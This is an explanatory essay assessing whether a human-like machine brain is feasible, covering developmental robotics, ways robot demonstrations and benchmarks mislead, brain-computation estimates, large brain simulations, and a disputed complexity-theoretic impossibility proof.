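# Can a human-like machine brain be built? The case for developmental robotics and the evidence so far

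## What is claimed, and how to tell evidence from promise

Developmental robotics is a field in which engineers and psychologists try to get machines to acquire skills and knowledge as infants do, step by step, through their own movements and contact with people. A developmental robot starts with a body, some senses and a few general ways of learning. Its builders leave out later skills, which the robot has to learn from experience, building each on earlier ones, much as an infant needs steady control of the head and trunk to reach well. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed raising a machine like a child, but researchers took up the idea systematically only around 2000.

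*Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), an early survey, described two purposes for the field. One is scientific. A psychologist with a theory of how babies learn to reach can build it into a robot and see whether the robot behaves as the babies do. The other is engineering, since what psychologists know about child development may help people build more independent and adaptable robots. The engineering purpose is the one that matters here. Lungarella and colleagues wrote that the search for machines that can learn many tasks, without a fixed list, was in essence the old search for human-like artificial intelligence. They hoped that robotics and developmental psychology together might supply a crucial part of the answer, but presented this as speculation.

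The description has not changed much since. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), developmental systems run on intrinsic motivation instead of goals set from outside. Intrinsic motivation is a reward the learner generates itself, for example when it is surprised or its predictions improve.

### What "machine brain" can mean

"Machine brain" can mean at least three things. It can mean a computer copy of the neurons and connections in a brain, which its builders hope will think because the original did. It can mean a machine with the same abilities as a person, whatever is inside it. Or it can mean a machine that acquires those abilities the way a child does.

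Achieving one of these would not mean achieving the others. An accurate copy could do nothing interesting, and Lungarella and colleagues thought that intelligence probably would not emerge just from simulating enough of the right kind of brain. A machine with a person's abilities might owe them to more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. And a robot that learned exactly as a child does might stall at the level of a toddler, which would be valuable to developmental psychology but commercially disappointing.

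Human-like cognition here means one system that perceives, acts, reasons, uses language and keeps learning across open-ended situations, with roughly as much experience as a person needs. This excludes a collection of separate programs, one for each job. The definition limits experience because picking up a new card game after two or three rounds is a human ability, which a machine that needed a million rounds would lack. Consciousness is a separate question that the tests below would not settle.

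Claims about machine brains also differ in strength. The weakest is that such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that no law of physics and no theorem rules it out. A stronger claim is that people could build one if they spent whatever money, electricity and time it took. The strongest is that building one is practical within, say, a few decades, with methods that somebody can already describe and at a price that a large company or a state would pay.

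Evidence for the weak claim does not support stronger ones. The sun proves that nuclear fusion works, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the price of a fusion power station. Similarly, human brains are good evidence that matter can think, but not evidence of how much an engineer would have to spend to build a machine that can.

The practical claim is the one that attracts money, and it is usually made about a specific product. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has called Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus the biggest product of any kind, ever, and has spoken of a production line that could eventually make a million a year. Many experts are more cautious and still expect a long wait before truly human-like robots that can do many different tasks become established in workplaces or homes, according to *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics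 unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (WTOP News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Even commercial success would leave the question about cognition open, because a robot could sell in the millions without thinking like a person.

### How such machines learn

Most current robot learning uses neural networks. A neural network is a program with many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The network takes in numbers from a camera and puts out commands to motors. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A procedure measures how far the network's output was from what its trainers wanted, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times.

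Trainers can express what they want in two main ways. They can record people steering a robot and train the network to copy the recordings. Or they can let the network try things out and score each attempt. This score is called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. An engineer usually writes the rule for the reward. Developmental roboticists would rather have the learner work out that rule from its own experience, which is why curiosity matters so much to them.

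Trial and error on a real robot is slow and wears out its motors, so much of it happens in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. A thousand simulated robots can practise at once without breaking anything. But the model's friction, weights and lighting never quite match the real ones, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Researchers call the trained program that chooses a robot's movements a policy. One kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, is a neural network that learns largely from robot demonstrations and turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

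### What a result is worth

A result supports a claim only so far as it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and it acts on the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 leaves everything where it was, however impressive the result looked.

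The numbers in this example are invented. Someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company has a robot able to do ordinary housework in any home. The company then releases a polished demonstration of the robot clearing a table. If the claim is true, such a demonstration is very likely, say 0.9. But a company without such a robot could rehearse with the same table for a month and release the best take, so the probability if the claim is false is also high, say 0.8. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9, and the 10% rises to about 11%.

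Suppose instead that the robot spends a year doing the housework in homes its builders have never seen. A capable robot might still break down within the year, so the probability of a successful year if the claim is true is only 0.5. If the claim is false, that probability is 0.02. The ratio is 25, so the odds that the claim is true go from 1 to 9 up to 25 to 9, which raises its probability from 10% to about 74%.

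The demonstration was the more likely of the two results if the company was right. But it was much weaker evidence, because it was nearly as likely if the company was wrong. Ten independent demonstrations of this sort would raise the 10% only to about 27%, and ten videos from one marketing department are far from independent. If the year in unseen homes went badly, that would be evidence too. The ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.98, and the 10% would fall to about 5%.

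Real results do not come with these numbers, and anyone who assigned 0.8 to a particular video would be guessing. Readers can still ask how a result could have come about if the claim were false.

### How results mislead

Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles in October 2024 shows how much of a robot demonstration can depend on human help. Guests met Optimus robots that served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors. Days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees stationed elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions and that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' capabilities, which roboticists call teleoperation. The same sources said that the robots could walk without outside control, according to the fuller text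 in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Tesla had not advertised the human help, although a voice from at least one robot acknowledged it, saying, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous."

If those accounts are right, the evening was decent evidence that Optimus could walk but almost none that it could chat or serve a drink unaided, since a remote operator can do both through any machine with hands and a loudspeaker. Tesla responded to the controversy by posting a video of the robot's capabilities, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024), but a video from Tesla was unlikely to settle doubts about Tesla's own event.

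Claims that a robot is being remotely controlled can also go beyond the evidence. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus that was handing out water bottles knocked some off a desk, moved both hands up towards its head and fell over backwards. Some viewers guessed that a remote operator had just pulled off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez was right to leave the cause open, because Tesla has trained its robots with workers who wear headsets, and a robot that learned from such recordings might conceivably make the same gesture without an operator.

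Teleoperation misleads only when the audience does not know about it. WTOP News reported that an engineer piloted Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas on stage in January 2026, and that the company said so. According to Fortune (2025), 1X's home robot Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a newspaper reporter's test, and 1X presents remote help from its staff as part of the product. Nobody seems to have measured how common teleoperation is. In The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a supplier of robot cameras had the impression that most of the humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or limited to very specific chores.

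The WTOP News story observes that robotics startups typically prefer videos to live shows because they can edit out the failures. A video of one success shows only that the robot succeeded once in an unknown number of attempts. Even an honest count of successes and failures may show little if the number of trials is small. For twenty successes in twenty trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at 83.2%. A robot that fails about one time in six would still succeed in all twenty trials once in forty such series. Telling a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials of each.

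Some results mislead because the experiment lacked a control condition, a version with one ingredient removed to show what that ingredient contributed. For example, a simulated robot told to put the salad dressing in the basket can do so without understanding the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot's movements stayed nearly the same. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. They then removed the dressing altogether, and the arm still went to the usual spot and closed on nothing. In a related check in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the instruction named tomato sauce, but the model carried out the butter task it had learned before.

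The simplest experimental control is a policy that does nothing. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. An idle policy would therefore have scored 2.5%, which matters because the tested policies also had low success rates.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, can also be too similar to the training data. The salad dressing comes from LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark on which strong models score above 90%. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks are identical to its training tasks, apart from imperceptibly small shifts in the objects' starting positions. When they shifted an object by more than 0.2 units, the success rates of two well-known vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and pi0, fell to zero.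 A stronger model, pi0.5, continued to succeed with shifts of up to roughly 0.4 units. The models had probably memorized movements for particular layouts.

That limit need not be permanent. *RageVLA* (2026) trains a policy with every object placed at random, and the policy's performance drops far more slowly than pi0.5's as objects move. The paper also includes the right control, which changed the object positions fed to the policy. The policy's behaviour changed as a result, so it was using those positions.

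Finally, a tiny test world can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. A world with five objects and four verbs allows only twenty commands. A program that picks an object and a verb at random is right one time in twenty, and a program that recognizes the object but guesses the verb is right one time in four. Running more trials does not fix this. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects rather than attempts, so a thousand grasps of three new mugs are a sample of three.

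### Six questions to put to any result

Any of these traps can produce a result even when the claim is false. The six questions below help readers spot them. The questions were written for this reference and are not a standard in the field, but each follows from something developmental roboticists say they want.

1. **What did the designers build in?** Lungarella and colleagues held that a designer should not try to engineer intelligence into a robot, and should supply basic mechanisms from which it can develop. The more of the final skill the starting kit contains, the less there is for learning to explain. No robot starts from nothing, though. Robots of that period had simple values such as a preference for light over darkness, and the survey left open how much a designer must define in advance. Over twenty years later, according to *From Language to Drives*, most developmental approaches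 still assume that the designer hard-codes the high-level purposes or that someone provides them in structured form.

2. **How much experience did it take?** An infant gets no correction for each muscle. Lungarella and colleagues pass on an argument from fellow roboticists that no teacher in a natural setting could provide such a detailed signal, or enough training data. A fair count includes simulated practice and the preparation before the test. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) lists what a success rate alone leaves out: how much new data engineers collected, how often they adjusted the set-up, and how often a person had to stop an unsafe motion.

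3. **Does the skill carry over to untrained cases?** In the developmental approach the engineer generally does not know the task when designing the robot, so a skill that works only on rehearsed cases misses the point. A demanding case is compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar elements. Zhou and colleagues found a model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, and that consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

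4. **How many kinds of ability does one system cover?** The stated ambition is to get beyond machines that learn a single task. Ten programs that each do one thing superbly do not meet it, because a person can let what they see, hear and remember bear on the same action.

5. **Does it keep learning without engineers?** *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) has in view a fully autonomous robot that must continuously learn new tasks and build harder ones out of easier ones. Lungarella and colleagues allow a human teacher in this, but no direct intervention by the designer. One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task destroys an old skill. Another, according to *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026), is that many studies of lifelong learning still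 assume fairly structured situations.

6. **Does it hold in the real world, under controls and when others repeat it?** Lungarella and colleagues wanted robots to learn by exploring the real world, and they named their own test of success: whether anyone would build truly autonomous "baby robots", and whether predictions from such robots would find empirical support. Good practice exists. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a team that runs 50 real attempts per task, policy and condition, in random order, with evaluators who do not know which policy is running. It also cites a project that compares policies double-blind across seven institutions, though without reporting confidence intervals.

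The importance of each question depends on the claim. Extensive built-in knowledge is strong evidence against the claim that a machine learned as a child does, but it hardly counts against the claim that the machine matches a person's abilities. For the claim that such a machine will be practical soon, the last two questions probably matter most, because a robot that needs an engineer for every new errand, or works only in the laboratory that built it, is expensive in ways a video does not show. A result can still be useful if the answer to one question is poor. For example, a robot that learns a single skill from very little experience can be good evidence about how much experience learning requires, even though it provides no evidence about breadth.

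## Computing power and simulations of the brain

The best reason to think that someone could build a machine brain is that a physical object, the human brain, already perceives, acts, reasons, talks and keeps learning for decades. It does all this on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, according to Head Topics' *ISTA Professor Tim Vogels Receives $3 Million for Brain Energy Research* (2026).

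That supports only the weak claim that a machine brain is possible in principle. It doesn't show how to build one, what it would cost or when it could be built. If the machine is a computer, even the weak claim also assumes that arithmetic can do what neurons do. This is probably true, since nobody has found a process in neurons that a computer clearly could not approximate. The 20 watts is what living cells need, so it is a poor guide to how much electricity chips would use.

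### How much computation a brain does

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike reaches thousands of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and at each one it nudges the next neuron towards or away from firing. A common way to estimate the brain's computation is to count these nudges:

operations per second = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

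The human brain has upward of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, according to *The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski). The number of synapses could be higher. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has between about 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. If every neuron in the brain had 10,000, the total would be nearly 10¹⁵.

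Golosio and colleagues also give a rate of up to about ten spikes per second for cortical neurons. Many neurons are silent most of the time, so the low estimate below assumes one spike every ten seconds. The number of operations per spike is the least certain input. The minimum is one addition, while 100 operations would be enough to model a synapse whose effect fades over time or depends on how recently it was active.

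| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike at each synapse | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 100 | 10¹⁸ |

The high estimate is 100,000 times the low one. A rough calculation gives a figure close to the middle estimate of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. Golosio and colleagues say that a patch of cortex smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events per second. The human cortex covers about 200,000 square millimetres, so the whole cortex would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴ per second.

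The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study he wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do, given the right software. His range agrees with the table, but this is weak confirmation because both come from modelling the brain's mechanisms. He warned that neuroscientists had reached no consensus and that his choice of experts might have biased his estimate downwards.

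According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that uses 20 joules per second can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can do per second. Carlsmith did not consider this kind of argument conclusive, since a computation that erases nothing would not be subject to the limit. But he put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10%.

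### What current machines can do

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that newer chips have overtaken, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. On the middle estimate, one chip already does as much arithmetic as a brain, but uses 35 times the power. On the low estimate, matching the brain's arithmetic would take only 7 watts, making the chip more efficient. On the high estimate, it would take a thousand chips and 700 kilowatts. For arithmetic alone, nobody knows whether the brain is vastly more efficient than any computer, as people often say it is.

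A data centre with 100,000 such chips would perform 10²⁰ operations per second and use 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. That equals the computing power of 100,000 brains on the middle estimate and 100 on the high one. Large companies would have built a human-like machine brain some time ago if it required only computing power.

Memory is a harder requirement to meet. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses would fill 1,250 chips, drawing almost 900 kilowatts in total, even if one chip could do the arithmetic. The chips would also have to send spikes to one another constantly. Carlsmith stated that his estimates set such constraints aside, so they don't show which computer would be big enough.

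In an ordinary computer, data shuttles between memory and processor. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips are an attempt to reduce this traffic. They typically keep the synapses next to the circuits that use them and compute mostly when a spike arrives. Engineers often test these chips on a shared model of a small piece of cortex with a realistic density of neurons and synapses. *Constructive community race*, a 2025 paper on this model, credits it with driving the field. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that ran the cortical circuit 20 times faster than biological real time. Such chips could make a brain-sized machine much cheaper to run, but engineers would still have to decide what to store in its synapses.

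### Running a brain and raising one

All these figures are for running a finished brain. Making one would take additional computation, and in machine learning, training usually takes far more than running the trained system. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

The corresponding figure for a person might be the computation their brain performs while they grow up. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the brain would perform roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. The imaginary data centre could do that many in under two hours at full speed.

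The problem is harder than this suggests, because a child starts with a body plan, a wiring plan and ways of learning that come from evolution. An engineer who does not know them has to discover them, perhaps by raising many machines that fail, and nobody knows how much time and computing that search would take. A robot that learns by handling real objects also cannot fit twenty years of experience into two hours, however fast its chips are, although many robots could share what they learn.

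### The largest simulations

Brain simulation takes a different route, which is to copy the finished article. Most of the very large simulations use a drastically simplified neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Incoming spikes produce a current I, which raises or lowers the neuron's voltage V, with R setting how strongly. The voltage also leaks back towards its resting value V_rest, at a pace set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and delivers the spike to the neuron's targets after a short delay. The simulation repeats this for every neuron in small time steps.

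A more detailed approach divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage in each. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex this way, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The modellers used measurements from two public collections, the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas, according to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*. The atlas maps pathways between regions, not single synapses, so the modellers had to use rules to set individual connections.

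The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated mouse cortex as in a resting state. The simulation had no body or task and produced no behaviour. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers helped build the model, nevertheless announced a frontier where understanding the brain literally means being able to build one. A simulation of a mouse cortex at rest gives little support to such a large claim.

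Golosio and colleagues project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could run a spiking network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated this, but their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 chips of another supercomputer, Leonardo. To test whether larger networks would fit in memory, they had four processes each build its share of the network, without building the rest or simulating any activity. The wiring was random, with 11,250 incoming connections per neuron, so the network is a good test of the software but a poor model of the human cortex.

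The same paper includes a smaller but much more biologically detailed network. It represents 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, each by a one-square-millimetre patch, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in all. It ran about 15 times slower than real time and reproduced the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetized monkey, but it did not perform any task.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a simulation of full human size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) lists LineShine as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2026. The paper does not state how much simulated time the run covered, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

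The researchers took their biological data from brain scans. They divided the brain into 19,968 small volumes and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used scans that trace nerve fibres to set the probability of a connection between any two volumes. This gave them at most about 400 million measured numbers for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000. They chose the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random, and random background input helped keep the neurons firing.

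Feng and colleagues also left out plasticity, the change in synapses that underlies learning, because biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. One of their memory-saving methods works only if synapses stay fixed. Instead of storing a synapse, the program regenerates it from a random seed each time it is needed, so any change from learning would be lost. This method cut memory use to about a fifth in a test.

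The biological results Feng and colleagues report are the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal condition and in one meant to resemble epilepsy, where they describe the firing as more irregular. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals from brain scanners. The run is a considerable feat of computing, but it provides almost no evidence about cognition, because a network of this size would have run equally well whether or not its wiring resembled a mind's.

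Most of the six questions hardly apply to these simulations. The designers built in everything, the networks gathered no experience, and there was no task to test whether a skill carried over. If other researchers repeated the simulations, that would confirm that the software works.

### What a wiring diagram adds

Random wiring is a stopgap for a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Biologists have connectomes for some small animals. In 2024 researchers published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the connections from the map, added predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and assumed that all neurons otherwise work alike. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it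 correctly predicted neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. They then tested further predictions in living flies.

This is better evidence for the copying approach than any of the giant simulations, because it could easily have failed, since a map with the wrong connections would have picked out the wrong neurons. But the model had no body and did not learn, and feeding is a reflex with a fairly short path from tongue to muscle.

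The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. A cheap laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons. Yet no simulation is known to reproduce the worm's whole range of behaviour, partly because a map of connections does not show how strong they are or how chemical signals alter them.

No detailed map of a whole human brain exists. One project in 2024 reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, and a whole brain is more than a million times that volume. The electron microscopes used for such detailed maps generally need preserved tissue, so nobody can map a living brain this way and then watch it learn.

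### The Human Brain Project

Europe tried to close this gap with the Human Brain Project, a large programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union money. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described the project's goal as a complete simulation of the human brain. According to TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing*, one of the project's divisions was to provide the computers for cell-level models up to the size of a full human brain.

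The project ended without such a simulation, and Futurism judged that it fell largely flat. That is fair about the headline goal but a little harsh on the rest of the work. Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist whose group works on the simulation program NEST, says in EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* that the program would not be where it is without support from the project and related efforts. Golosio and colleagues built their software on NEST. But later work also counts against the original plan, because Feng and colleagues reached full human size three years after the project closed without gaining the understanding that was supposed to come with it.

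### Is hardware or knowledge the tighter limit?

Lack of knowledge probably limits attempts to copy a brain more than lack of computing power does. Simulating the worm's brain has not required a supercomputer for decades, and Feng and colleagues left out learning because too little was known about its biology. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view about digital twins, models of one particular person's brain that researchers keep updating from measurements, in a 2026 review summarized by The Brighter Side of News. They argue that the biggest barrier is how completely and how often scientists can measure a brain. A digital twin is a more demanding goal than a machine that thinks, though, because such a machine need not be a copy of anyone.

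Some researchers put more weight on hardware. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex, says in GEN's *Brain simulation*, "We can run these kinds of brain simulations effectively with enough computing power." The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, about 1,800 times as many as the mouse model. Simulating them in the same detail and in real time would take a further 32 times as much computing power, or nearly 60,000 Fugaku supercomputers if the power needed per neuron stayed the same. Hardware is therefore a severe limit if thinking depends on the compartments inside neurons. Speed also matters for learning, because a simulated child that ran 32 times slower than real time would need 640 years to reach the age of twenty.

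A better argument for more computing power is that it can substitute for knowledge. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Stanford researchers plan to apply this approach to the brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Developmental roboticists also use computation and data in place of knowledge, but without copying a brain. They do not need to know the strength of any human synapse if they can find a learning method that works and give it enough experience.

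## A mathematical argument that human-like learning is infeasible

Developmental roboticists need a learning method that works in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) conclude from a mathematical proof that no such method can exist for human-like cognition. If they are right, more chips would hardly help, and no approach that relies on learning from examples could produce a human-like machine brain in practice.

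They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute that a machine brain is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. The complexity proof neither supports nor undermines this separate argument.

### Why exponential growth matters

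Suppose a program has to try every setting of n on-off switches. There are 2ⁿ settings. A computer that tries 10¹⁵ settings per second finishes 50 switches in about one second, but it needs 40 million years for 100 switches. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time.

Now suppose a faster method needs only n³ steps. For 100 switches that is a million steps, which take the original computer a billionth of a second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in at most about n^c steps as n grows, where c is a fixed number, and intractable if no such method exists.

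### What the engineer has to find

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with advantages no real engineer has. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s. The length of s is n, which measures how complex the situations are. The examples come from a distribution D, which sets how likely each pair is. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, for which

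P[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s| and |B| are the numbers of behaviours in the two sets, so |B_s| ÷ |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The term ε(n) is the required margin over guessing. It can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

This is a very low bar. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the required margin over guessing is 1/10,000, so a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method can also be unreliable, because its probability of producing such a program, δ(n), can be as small as that margin. A proof that Ingenia cannot meet even this standard would also rule out meeting any higher one.

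### How the proof works

The proof relies on the known difficulty of another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: some fast program of size at most k gives the right y every time.
- Chance: no program of size at most k is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The excess over one half eventually shrinks faster than any 1/n^d.

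The solver only has to say which is true, but it must do so from the examples alone. This can be hard even though perfect prediction is very different from guessing. If a cipher with a secret key produced each y, a short program containing the key would predict every y, but the examples would look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

A shortage of examples is not what makes this hard. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to choose among N programs:

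examples = (ln N + ln(1/q)) ÷ e

Here e is the error rate the learner will tolerate and q is the risk of being misled by unlucky examples. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. With e = 10% and q = 1%, about 7,000 examples are enough that any program that fits them all will very probably be right in at least 90% of new cases. But finding a program that fits could mean searching through about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

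In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them, as with a completed sudoku. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues use Hirahara's result in a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves Ingenia's problem.
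2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K equal to k.
3. M returns a program. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this a manageable number of times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

This procedure would almost always give the right answer. If "perfect" is true, a good program exists, and M finds one often enough that the repetitions will produce one. If "chance" is true, no good program exists. M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

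The contradiction depends on the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast solution. Without it, an NP-hard problem could be tractable. The assumption must also cover methods that, like the procedure above, use random samples and may occasionally err. Computer scientists write it as NP ⊄ BPP. Most of them believe it, but nobody has proved it.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like until somebody tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, because they consider them as open-ended as cognition as a whole. They think building a mind in pieces would not help, since a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because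 inevitability would require a method that is bound to succeed in a realistic time.

Van Rooij and colleagues say their theorem predicts the failures of current AI systems in careful tests. But these failures are also likely if human-like AI is feasible and nobody has built it yet, so they are weak evidence for the theorem's relevance.

Their claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard is hard to believe. Almost every random string of characters is a nonsensical reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly to one question in a hundred would beat guessing by nearly a full percentage point. Ordinary chatbots do far better than that. A defender could answer that the margin will vanish as situations become more complex, but that follows only if the theorem applies to human behaviour.

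### All distributions or only the human one?

The main objection comes from the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he traces the error to the use of the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

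The difference matters at step 2, where M receives examples that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those examples, and then there is no contradiction. The proof works only if M must succeed "regardless of the distribution", in the words of the original paper's appendix.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns problems of growing size. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is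 above or below a threshold is easy for images of any size, yet the argument would imply that it is intractable too.

Hirahara's theorem still holds. The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance is also sound if Ingenia's problem means learning every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. On the usual assumption, it follows that no fast method can learn all such distributions. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

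The step from every distribution to the human one fails, so the theorem does not show that AI systems must be decoys, that single abilities are out of reach, or that building a mind in pieces is hopeless. A weaker form of the complaint about inevitability still holds, because nobody has proved that learning from data will succeed either. Guerzhoy agrees and does not claim that human-like AI is learnable.

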